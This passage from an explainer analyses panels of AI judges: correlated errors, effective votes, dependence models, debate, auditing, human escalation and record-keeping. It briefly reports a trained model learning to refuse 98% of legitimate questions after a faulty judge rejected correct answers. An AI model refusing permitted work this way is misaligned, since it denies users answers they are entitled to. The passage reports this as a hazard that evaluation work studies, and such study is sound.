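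The comparison changes if the judges share errors. For example, all three might read the same English transcripts and miss that the model helps when someone asks in another language. If they always make the same mistakes about refusals, three yeses give no more evidence than one. The chance that the model reliably refuses is then 80%, and the chance that at least one ground holds is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 95\%$. Three judges who examined different grounds would still give 99.2% if their mistakes about different questions are independent. So agreement for different reasons can be stronger evidence than agreement for the same reason, but only if the judges haven't rejected each other's reasons.

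Different reasons can also have a common cause. A well-written safety report might lead all three judges to vote for release, and each then gives a different ground to justify its vote. In the extreme case, the judges are all right together 80% of the time and all wrong together 20% of the time. If each says yes to a different ground, then either every ground holds or none does, and the chance that release is safe is 80%, again below the 87.5% at the start. The value of agreement therefore depends heavily on how often judges are wrong together.

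### The effective number of votes

To measure how much the judges' errors overlap, a developer needs a set of outputs whose correct verdicts are known. Each judge gets a mark of 1 for every output it gets wrong and 0 for every one it gets right. The *error correlation* $r$ is the correlation between two judges' marks, averaged over all pairs of judges. For example, two judges that are each wrong on 30% of outputs would both be wrong on 9% if their errors were independent, but on about 18% if their errors had a correlation of 0.44.

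If each of $n$ judges' marks has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of their marks has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

The average of $m$ independent marks has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally stable:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

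The statistician Leslie Kish developed this formula for surveys, in which people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. For nine judges with an error correlation of 0.44, it gives

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.44} = \frac{9}{4.52} = 1.99.$$

Adding judges hardly helps. Twenty with the same correlation are worth 2.14 votes, and no number of them can exceed $1/0.44 = 2.27$.

### Nine judges compared with the best single judge

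The figure of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli of Apple tested nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The judges answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference, which has three possible answers, and AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations is more plausible. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The judges also compared 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses from RewardBench, a benchmark with fixed correct answers.

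Kohli then simulated what the panel would have scored if the judges had kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently.

| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
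| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three datasets and nearly tied with it on the fourth. Five judges provided 90% of the nine judges' effective votes on MNLI, and removing any one of six judges made the panel slightly more accurate. Changing the prompt wording, label order or sampling temperature barely affected the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the effective votes fell to 1.94.

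On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. If two independent judges are each right 68% of the time, about the average for this panel, and their mistakes divide evenly between the two wrong labels, they are wrong about 10% of the time when they agree. A unanimous vote of nine was therefore worth about as much as agreement between two independent judges. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than divided ones, which were wrong 37% of the time.

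Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 questions that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the sample on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But disagreement among people doesn't explain the results on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't depend on a vote and the errors were even more correlated. Also, a developer needs known answers to identify the best single judge, and has to hope that it stays the best on new outputs.

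Kohli also estimated that groups of human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The estimate is rough because Kohli treated annotators as interchangeable and drew ten answers per question from the pooled responses instead of tracking each annotator across questions.

#### Newer judges

Kohli's judges are about a year out of date, but newer models have even more correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three gave only 1.41 effective votes. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding three Gemini models and five small open-weight ones raised the effective votes to 3.83, because the small models made different mistakes, but accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.5%. On a set of safety comparisons,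 the larger panel was more accurate than the original three, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

A developer shouldn't choose a panel just to maximise its effective votes, since weak judges can raise that number by making unusual mistakes. A low number also doesn't prove that a panel is useless. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested automatic labelling of products for online shops, 21 judges had only about 2.6 effective votes but were more accurate together than any one of them.

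The number of effective votes can rise even as the panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues took votes from ten judges and reversed the correct answers on up to 20% of the response pairs. They chose pairs on which judges with a known bias towards one position had backed the response now counted as wrong. The majority was wrong on nearly all of the reversed pairs, but the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the number of effective votes calculated from it rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A single average can't show that a few judges share a weakness, so a developer should also check the correlation for each pair of judges.

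### Modelling which judges vote together

A more detailed approach is to estimate how strongly each pair of judges votes together and take that into account when combining votes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model that physicists developed for magnets. Let $J_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ accepts an output and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y$ be the correct answer. The probability of a whole set of votes is

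$$\Pr(J \mid y) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\Bigr).$$

The number $h_j$ measures how readily judge $j$ accepts outputs of that kind. The *coupling* $W_{jk}$ is positive when judges $j$ and $k$ accept together more often than their separate tendencies would explain. A program can fit the model without known answers by alternating between estimating the correct answers from the votes and re-estimating the couplings from those answers.

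In one constructed example, the first of three judges rejects an output and the other two accept it. Multiplying the judges' individual records, as if they were independent, gives a 97% chance that the output is acceptable. Accounting for how they vote together lowers that chance to 4%, because that combination of votes almost never occurs for an acceptable output. The example is extreme, since two of the judges are usually wrong, but it shows that knowing each judge's accuracy isn't enough.

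The researchers also tried the method on real votes from ten models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek.

| Task | Plain majority vote | Vote weighted by estimated reliability | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a news summary correct? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.1% |

These gains are much larger than any in Kohli's tests, where standard ways of weighting judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through correlated errors. A method that used the correlations raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI. The two studies used different tasks, judges and methods, so a developer can't assume that a dependence model will help without testing it on outputs with known answers. The test should also include the best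 single judge, which the table above leaves out.

Choosing judges from several companies is sensible, but it doesn't make them independent. For toxic comments, the average coupling was between 0.44 and 0.57 for models from the same company and 0.30 for models from different companies. For relevant passages, the difference was small (0.40–0.48 against 0.38). For summaries, Anthropic's models were strongly coupled with each other (0.32, against 0.11 across companies), while DeepSeek's were slightly less coupled than models from different companies. Kohli found that model family had little effect, and the three pairs with the most similar errors on MNLI were all pairs of models from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

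### Agreement based on surface features

Judges from different companies may make the same mistakes because they reward the same features. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score texts that 32 models had written for 100 tasks. One text, a pitch to investors for an education company in China, promised rapid growth from tutoring schoolchildren. The judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections. All three missed that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021.

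The researchers then had each judge write down background knowledge on the subject, list its possible biases, and draw up its own grading scheme before scoring. Claude's score for the pitch fell from 9.3 to 6.5, and GPT gave it 3.7. Gemini still gave it 9.9. Across the texts by two of the models, the average correlation between judges' scores fell from 0.70 to 0.52 at the lowest temperature setting.

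Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement came from shared reliance on fluency, formatting and tone. The pitch supports this, but the correlation may also have fallen because judges with different grading schemes score different things. The scheme made a large difference in another of their experiments. The correlation was about 0.24 when each judge wrote its own scheme, and 0.62 when all the judges wrote their own criteria under the same five headings, such as "style" and "structure". Agreement also rose on educational and academic writing when judges first recalled what they knew, which suggests that the extra step did more than add noise. The study had no human scores, so it can't establish which scores were more accurate.

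Either explanation should make a developer cautious when judges give matching reasons. If three judges accept an answer because it is "clear and well structured", they may be responding to the same polish or repeating a heading from the rubric. A reason such as "the answer names the correct gas" is better evidence, because somebody can check it.

Agreement between AI judges can also exceed their agreement with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three senior law students and three AI judges rated GPT-5.4's analyses of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Agreement on how thorough the analysis was, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the students. Each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33).

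The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the students gave almost everything a 4 or 5 and were within one point of each other 87% of the time, which leaves little variation for alpha to measure. If their scores are as noisy as an alpha of 0.09 implies, even a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.5 with the average of three students. On conciseness, the AI judges agreed no more than the students did (0.08 and 0.11). The study shows that high agreement among AI judges can't replace a comparison with people, but it doesn't show that the judges share a particular error.

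### Whether to drop the weaker judges

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against keeping only the best judges when a panel does worse than its best member, if the developer wants a probability instead of a bare verdict. A panel's probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the outputs it gives an 80% chance of being acceptable really are acceptable. To calibrate a panel, the developer compares its raw scores with known answers on some of the outputs and fits a curve that corrects the scores.

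Weak judges can help with this. A judge that is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the program can reverse its votes. A mediocre judge's disagreement may also be a sign that an output is difficult. Li proves that if the program knows exactly how reliable the judges are, adding another judge can never make the best achievable probabilities worse. With real data, though, the program has to estimate reliability from a limited number of outputs.

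Li tested this on four benchmarks with between 38 and 174 judges, and measured loss as the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct answer, so lower is better. Before calibration, keeping only the best judges helped. On JudgeBench, the three most accurate judges were right 80.3% of the time and the full panel 73.9%. After calibration, the full panel did better than the top three or top five on all four benchmarks. Its loss was 0.016 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.019 for the top five, and 0.006 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.013. Among the main comparisons, only the top ten judges on LLMBar roughly matched or slightly beat the full panel.

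These losses are suspiciously low. Each output whose correct answer gets a probability of 50% or less adds at least $\ln 2 = 0.69$ to the total loss, so with an average of 0.016, at most 2.3% of outputs can be of this kind. The calibrated panel must therefore have been right at least 97.7% of the time on JudgeBench, up from 73.9% before calibration. A curve that only rescales the panel's score should not produce such a jump. The jump could occur if the correct answer nearly always had the same code in the data, because the curve could then learn to predict that code regardless of the judges' verdicts. Until someone rules this out, Li's proof is a better reason than the benchmark results for keeping weak judges.

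The practical advice is still reasonable. It is to drop a judge if the program often can't read its verdicts, but not only because its accuracy is low. Li suggests a minimum of 90% readable verdicts. But this work gives little support for running a large panel when a developer needs only a yes or no and has no known answers for calibration.

### Checks before treating unanimity as confidence

A developer can run most of these checks on one set of outputs that people have carefully labelled. Kohli's estimates of effective votes stabilised after 200 to 300 outputs. The labelled set should resemble the outputs the panel will judge, and the developer should repeat the checks when the models, the prompt or the task changes.

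1. **Count the errors among unanimous verdicts.** This is the most direct measure of what unanimity is worth, and it requires no assumption about independence. Count acceptances and rejections separately, because a panel can be reliable about one and not the other. Finding no errors in 100 unanimous verdicts is still compatible with a true error rate of 3%, since $0.97^{100}$ is about 5%.

2. **Compare how often the panel is unanimous with how often independent judges would be.** If $n$ judges are each right with probability $p$ on a yes-or-no question, they are unanimous $p^n + (1-p)^n$ of the time. That is 73% for three judges at 90%, but only 3% for nine at 68%, whereas Kohli's nine were unanimous 32% of the time. As Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out, some dissent is normal even in an excellent panel.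 With twenty independent judges at 90%, at least two will be on each side 61% of the time, although the majority is almost never wrong. Too little dissent may mean that the judges share errors, or only that many of the questions are easy, so the comparison should be made within groups of similar difficulty.

3. **Calculate the error correlation for every pair of judges, and then the effective votes.** Kohli recommends caution when the effective votes are less than half the number of judges. This happens whenever $r$ exceeds $1/(n-1)$, which is 0.5 for three judges but only 0.125 for nine, so almost any large panel will fail.

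4. **Compare the panel with its best member.** Choose that judge on half of the labelled outputs and test it on the other half. Otherwise, luck will make it look better than it is.

5. **Ask every judge about every ground.** Unanimous acceptance deserves less trust if most of the judges reject each ground, as in the 49% example.

6. **Test polished outputs that have a serious flaw.** The pitch for a banned business is a good model. If all the judges accept several such outputs, their agreement on other well-written outputs may reflect the writing.

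7. **Count outputs, not votes, when comparing two systems.** Ten judges who each compare 100 pairs of responses cast 1,000 votes, but they don't provide 1,000 independent observations. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' simulated comparisons, treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when each pair counted once.

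## Acting on a verdict that has no majority reason

When judges agree on a verdict but not on a reason, the developer has to decide how to handle both the output and the disagreement. Many systems use only the vote. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which pools the answers of several models that each solve a problem once, treats a unanimous answer as trustworthy and escalates a problem when the answers are split. Like any check that compares only verdicts, this rule misses a split in the reasons.

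### What a vote discards

Suppose three judges check drafts of the chatbot's advice on ibuprofen. Half the drafts are good, the judges' errors are independent, and the developer knows from earlier drafts how often a judge gives each kind of report.

| What the judge reports | Vote | Share of reports on good drafts | Share of reports on bad drafts | Effect on the odds that the draft is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
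| Checked the dose and found it correct | Accept | 60% | 10% | × 6 |
| Saw nothing wrong | Accept | 30% | 20% | × 1.5 |
| Has a vague objection | Reject | 8% | 20% | × 0.4 |
| Quotes a wrong dose | Reject | 2% | 50% | × 0.04 |

Panel A and panel B each accept a draft by two votes to one. In panel A, two judges checked the dose and the third has a vague objection, so the odds that the draft is good are 6 × 6 × 0.4 = 14.4 to one, or 94%. In panel B, two judges saw nothing wrong and the third quotes a wrong dose, so the odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.09 to one, or 8%. The developer should show panel A's draft to the user and send panel B's back to have the dose corrected.

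Someone who sees only the tallies can't tell these drafts apart. Judges accept 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones, so each acceptance multiplies the odds that a draft is good by 3 and each rejection divides them by 7. Two acceptances and one rejection give both drafts odds of 9/7, or a 56% chance of being good. Across all drafts, a reader of the full reports would make the right decision 93% of the time and a reader of the tallies 88%. Tallies also leave out information when the vote is unanimous. If all three judges accept, the chance that the draft is good is 99.5% if they all checked the dose, but 77% if they all just saw nothing wrong.

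Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, analyse this loss with a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. Let $s$ be the truth about the draft, $d$ the judges' full evidence and $v$ the tally. The tally is a *garbling* of the evidence if

$$\Pr(v \mid s) = \sum_d \kappa(v \mid d)\,\Pr(d \mid s),$$

where the rule $\kappa$, which turns evidence into a tally, doesn't depend on $s$. A vote fits this description because a program can turn each report into "accept" or "reject" without knowing whether the draft is good. Blackwell proved that someone who uses information correctly never does better with the garbled version, whatever the decision. Zhang and colleagues show that the outcome of a debate is also a garbling of the evidence that the judges hold between them.

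The theorem supports keeping each judge's verdict and its answer on every ground, since anyone can recompute the tally from that record. It doesn't show that a model given all the reasons will decide better than a vote, because the model may misjudge how reliable each reason is. The theorem also assumes the judges' evidence is fixed, but an objection during a debate might lead a judge to recheck the dose and find something new.

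Nobody can collect all the information in a model, so Zhang and colleagues approximate the pooled evidence by multiplying the judges' estimated probabilities for each answer. With five small models and six sets of multiple-choice questions, this method was 2.7 to 11.8 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The multiplication is exact only if the judges' evidence is independent, and it makes the panel overconfident when the judges share errors.

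### Five ways to handle the split

| Option | When it suits | Extra cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the verdict and store no rule | Only this output matters | None | The same split keeps coming back |
| Ask every judge about the disputed ground | The judges may share a ground that only one of them wrote down | One short call per judge | Judges accept a ground but reject outputs that it covers |
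| Let the judges debate | One judge may have missed evidence that another found | Several long calls per judge | Judges move toward the majority whether or not it is right |
| Have another model examine the point of difference | The judges differ about a fact | About one call per point | The examiner overturns verdicts that were right |
| Send the case to a person | The judges differ about policy, or a mistake would do serious harm | A person's time and a delay | Reviewers approve whatever the panel decided |

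#### Using the verdict and storing no rule

Agreement on the verdict is enough to show or block one output, unless the different reasons are a sign that the verdict is wrong. They seem to be a weak sign of that. In *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), a small model answered medical exam questions eight times each. On one set of questions, all eight first-round answers agreed for 746 questions, and the agreed answer was wrong for 100 of them. A language model then estimated how far the concluding claims of the eight explanations implied one another.

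When a correct and an incorrect unanimous answer are paired at random, the correct one has the more consistent reasons 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The answers came from asking one model repeatedly, so the result may differ for a panel of several models. Still, this result gives a developer little reason to overturn a verdict just because the reasons differ.

#### Asking every judge about the disputed ground

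Asking three judges about a disputed ground would cost about half a cent at the prices Han and Kim (2026) paid. For *Agreement Without Alignment*, they spent $237 on about 130,000 short calls to five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or roughly 0.2 cents per call.

After acting on the verdict, a developer may rewrite the rubric until the judges agree, but this can make them consistently apply a reading that people don't share. Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the rubric clauses on which judges disagreed most. For news summaries, this raised the judges' agreement with each other by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha but didn't detectably change their agreement with expert ratings. Rewriting the same number of other clauses barely affected the judges' agreement with each other. On medical conversations and general chat, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.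 The developer should therefore compare the new verdicts with human ones before keeping the rewritten rubric.

#### Letting the judges debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared people and AI models as judges of the same debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life. Judges chose the claim they thought was true before and after reading the debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The AI judges had less to gain because they already knew many of the facts.

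In further experiments, the judges discussed the claims among themselves, which is closer to what a panel would do. Human accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before discussion to 62.2% after. Combining people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, did best at 65.3%. For the AI panels, the researchers prompted some judges with a true general belief about the topic and others with a false one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

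The judges mostly followed the majority. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, minority judges who were right switched more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong (17.7%), though chance could explain that gap. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from five different models, but those judges also had different personas, so the gain may not have come from mixing models. The prompted false beliefs make these panels unlike ordinary ones, and the models are much less capable than current judges.

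Giving judges different roles to encourage debate carries a related risk, because the roles can make the final score less accurate. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, had a strict and a lenient judge score Korean essays from 1 to 5, read each other's scores and reasons, and revise over four rounds. Averaged over six small models, the final score was 2.90, compared with 3.35 from a single neutral judge and 3.49 from people. The final score was closer to the strict judge's solo score than to the lenient judge's, so the two roles didn't cancel out. The typical error (root mean square) rose from 0.64 points with one neutral judge to 0.94. It was 0.73 when two neutral judges debated, which suggests that the assigned roles caused most of the increase. The pattern was the same for news summaries.

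None of these experiments tested judges who agree on the verdict and debate only the reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) came closer by comparing the explanations of AI agents that gave the same answer to a medical question. In its opening example, three agents correctly recommend the drug atropine for a slow heartbeat but describe three incompatible mechanisms. On one set of 499 questions, a round of debate cut the share of matched reasoning steps that contradicted each other from 14.4% to 5.4%, though some of that fall may come from hard questions that dropped out because no majority emerged. The agents' reasoning also became slightly less similar, with the similarity score falling from 0.80 to 0.77 out of 1.

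Wang and Yang then required each agent to state a claim, name the medical fact behind it, and say whether it agreed with specific claims by the others. Similarity rose from 0.84 to 0.91 during the debate, and the agents produced about 9% more output. Agents that must comment on each other's claims will naturally use similar words, so the rise may overstate how much they came to agree. But the format resembles asking every judge about every ground, which a developer can do without letting the judges see each other's votes.

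#### Having another model examine the point of difference

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, software that looks for the step where agents' reasoning diverges. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges similar ones into a tree that branches wherever the agents differ. At each branch, an auditing model compares the next few steps on each side, in light of the shared steps, and picks the side with better support. The researchers also trained the auditor on cases chosen to discourage it from simply picking the side that more agents took.

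This method was about 3 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote across four ways of organising the agents and four sets of questions. The gain came from questions that the majority got wrong but at least one agent got right.

| Method | School mathematics, majority wrong | School mathematics, majority right | Competition mathematics, majority wrong | Competition mathematics, majority right |
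|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| A model that judges the full reasoning | 6.7% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 83.3% |
| AgentAuditor | 65.4% | 97.3% | 81.8% | 91.7% |

On school mathematics, the auditor corrects 65.4% of the cases the majority gets wrong and makes wrong 2.7% of those it gets right. It is therefore worth using if the majority gets more than about 4 cases wrong for every 100 it gets right (2.7/65.4). On competition mathematics, the threshold is about 10. The auditor used 973 tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per question, compared with 1,762 for a model that judges the full reasoning. These tests used small, older models, and the gains shrank as the models improved.

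If the remaining lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, AgentAuditor returns that answer without settling which reason was right. To settle that, a developer would have to show the auditor the judges' reasons even when the verdicts match. This should work in the atropine example, because a pharmacology textbook can confirm that the drug blocks muscarinic receptors. It won't work for the bleach answer, because whether public availability is enough to make an answer acceptable is a policy choice that no evidence in the judges' reasoning can settle.

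A developer can test whether an extra model is worth calling before adding it. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use labelled outputs to learn what each full pattern of judges' answers implies, instead of counting votes. They add a judge only if its answer noticeably improves the predictions, either in general or for one type of output. On comparisons designed to mislead judges, this policy made 3.5 calls on average and was right 73.3% of the time, against 66.9% for a fixed panel of seven. On another set, it called only one judge because the others improved the predictions too little.

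#### Sending the case to a person

A person can settle a question of policy, and should settle the rule as well as the individual case. For example, correcting one score in the Thai bar exam that Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied would leave the same gap in the grading rules for the next answer.

People can't review every output, so the developer needs a way to choose which ones to review. Wang, Wang and Yang challenged each unanimous medical answer with documents that seemed to contradict it, then had the model answer again. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed 14.0–26.5% of the time when it had been wrong and 3.3–5.5% of the time when it had been right.

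That difference is useful but small. In one version of the test, with neutral instructions, about 12 of the 100 wrong answers changed (12.0%), as did about 23 of the 646 right ones (3.6%). Only a third of the changed answers had been wrong, and 88 wrong answers did not change. A rule that combined this test with the consistency of the reasons answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%, and left the rest for a clinician. The challenge took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds to produce the original answers.

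Seeing the panel's answer first can mislead a reviewer. Wang and colleagues cite a trial in which wrong suggestions from an AI model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a system that guards against this by having the first reviewer label the conversation without seeing the AI judge's label. If the two labels differ, a stronger reviewer sees both, along with the judge's reasoning, and decides. When the panel splits on reasons, the first reviewer should write down both a verdict and a reason before seeing the panel's.

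### What verdict-only labels teach a model

When a developer trains a chatbot on the panel's verdicts, an accepted answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one 0. As with the single bleach verdict, the label doesn't say which feature earned the reward. Let $x_P$, $x_W$ and $x_N$ be 1 if an answer's information is public, if it works as a warning, and if it has no quantities, and let the model learn to expect a reward of

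$$r = w_P x_P + w_W x_W + w_N x_N.$$

If every accepted answer in the training set has all three features and every rejected answer has none, any weights that add up to 1 fit the labels perfectly. The toxicology answer is public, but it isn't a warning and it contains quantities. A model with all its weight on $w_P$ would predict a reward of 1 for it, while a model with all its weight on $w_N$ would predict 0.

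*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) makes this point more generally. Two versions of a model that receive the same pattern of passes and fails on every criterion can't be told apart without outside evidence, so training can change anything that doesn't affect the verdicts. A grade between pass and fail reveals some of those changes.

A mistaken reason for a verdict does more harm in training than an isolated mistake. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training experiments in which models learned to answer factual questions or decline. When a judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question only. But when a judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, the model learned to refuse 98% of new questions of that kind. The overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem. A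 panel that wrongly accepts one toxicology answer may therefore do little damage, but a panel that accepts every answer whose information is already public could teach the model a general habit of giving such answers.

Developers who train AI judges face the same problem, because they usually reward a judge only for the correct verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that this ignores any written reasons in the training data and gives every part of the judge's reasoning equal credit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example of what can go wrong in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. A user asked for adverts for something called "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the response that a human expert preferred. o3 identified that the other response left out the name and broke the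 limit, and it matched three of the expert's four reasons. The smaller o3-mini matched none, and cited the winner's emoji and its claim to be under 100 characters.

The researchers then trained a judge with a reward that multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict:

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}.$$

In this training method, a judge gets no reward for a correct verdict if it gives none of the human reasons. The training raised the share of human reasons the judge recovered, from 25% to 37%, and beat training on verdicts alone by 3 and 7 percentage points on two benchmarks. The method needs people's written reasons for comparison. *Judging the Justification* (2026) doesn't need them, because it rates whether a judge's reasoning is sound, covers what matters and supports the verdict.

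A developer who trains a chatbot could similarly give the full reward only to accepted answers that satisfy a ground most judges support, and keep other accepted answers out of the training set until someone settles the rule. The developer would have to check what this removes, because if every disputed answer about chemicals is left out, the model could learn nothing about chemicals.

### What to record

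Current tools often keep the reasons but don't count them. TruLens' *LLM Jury* documents a panel feature in a library for evaluating AI applications. The feature combines the judges' scores by mean, median, majority vote or another formula, and puts each judge's score and explanation into a single block of text. A person can read the explanations, but the software has no field for how many judges accept a given ground. If one judge fails to respond, the software logs a warning and combines the remaining scores, so an auditor should also check how many judges contributed to a result.

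*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a fuller record for a system that decides whether patients qualify for clinical trials. For each decision, the record lists the steps that led to it, the assumptions the system made about missing information, and the *pivotal conditions*, which are the changes that would reverse the decision. An auditor can use the pivotal conditions to test the record.

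The following record applies these ideas to the five judges whose grounds crossed when they considered the bleach answer. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Why bleach and ammonia must never be mixed |
| Panel | Five judges, all responded; model, prompt and rubric versions attached |
| Verdict | Accept, 3–2 |
| Support for "the information is public" | 1 of 5 (judge 1) |
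| Support for "the maker or a health agency published it" | 2 of 5 (judges 1 and 2) |
| Support for "it works as a warning" | 1 of 5 (judge 3) |
| Grounds rejected | All three, since none has three votes |
| Support for a decoy, "it uses complete sentences" | 0 of 5 |
| Dissent | Judges 4 and 5: naming the two products tells a reader how to make the gas |
| Tested change | Without the warning, the panel rejects the answer 3–2 in five runs out of five |
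| Action taken | Answer shown; a person will decide whether official publication is enough |
| Use in training | Excluded until that decision |
| May it guide later cases? | No: not as an example for judges, and not as a rule in the rubric |

The tested change confirms that judge 3's vote depended on the warning and that the verdict depended on judge 3. But four of the five judges rejected "it works as a warning", so it still isn't the panel's reason.

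If the person decides that official publication is enough, the developer should add that rule to the rubric under the person's name, not the panel's, and leave the record as it is. The developer can also search the records for other outputs with the same disputed ground. If there are hundreds, the rubric has a gap that will keep splitting the panel, and settling it once will take less work than reviewing each output.
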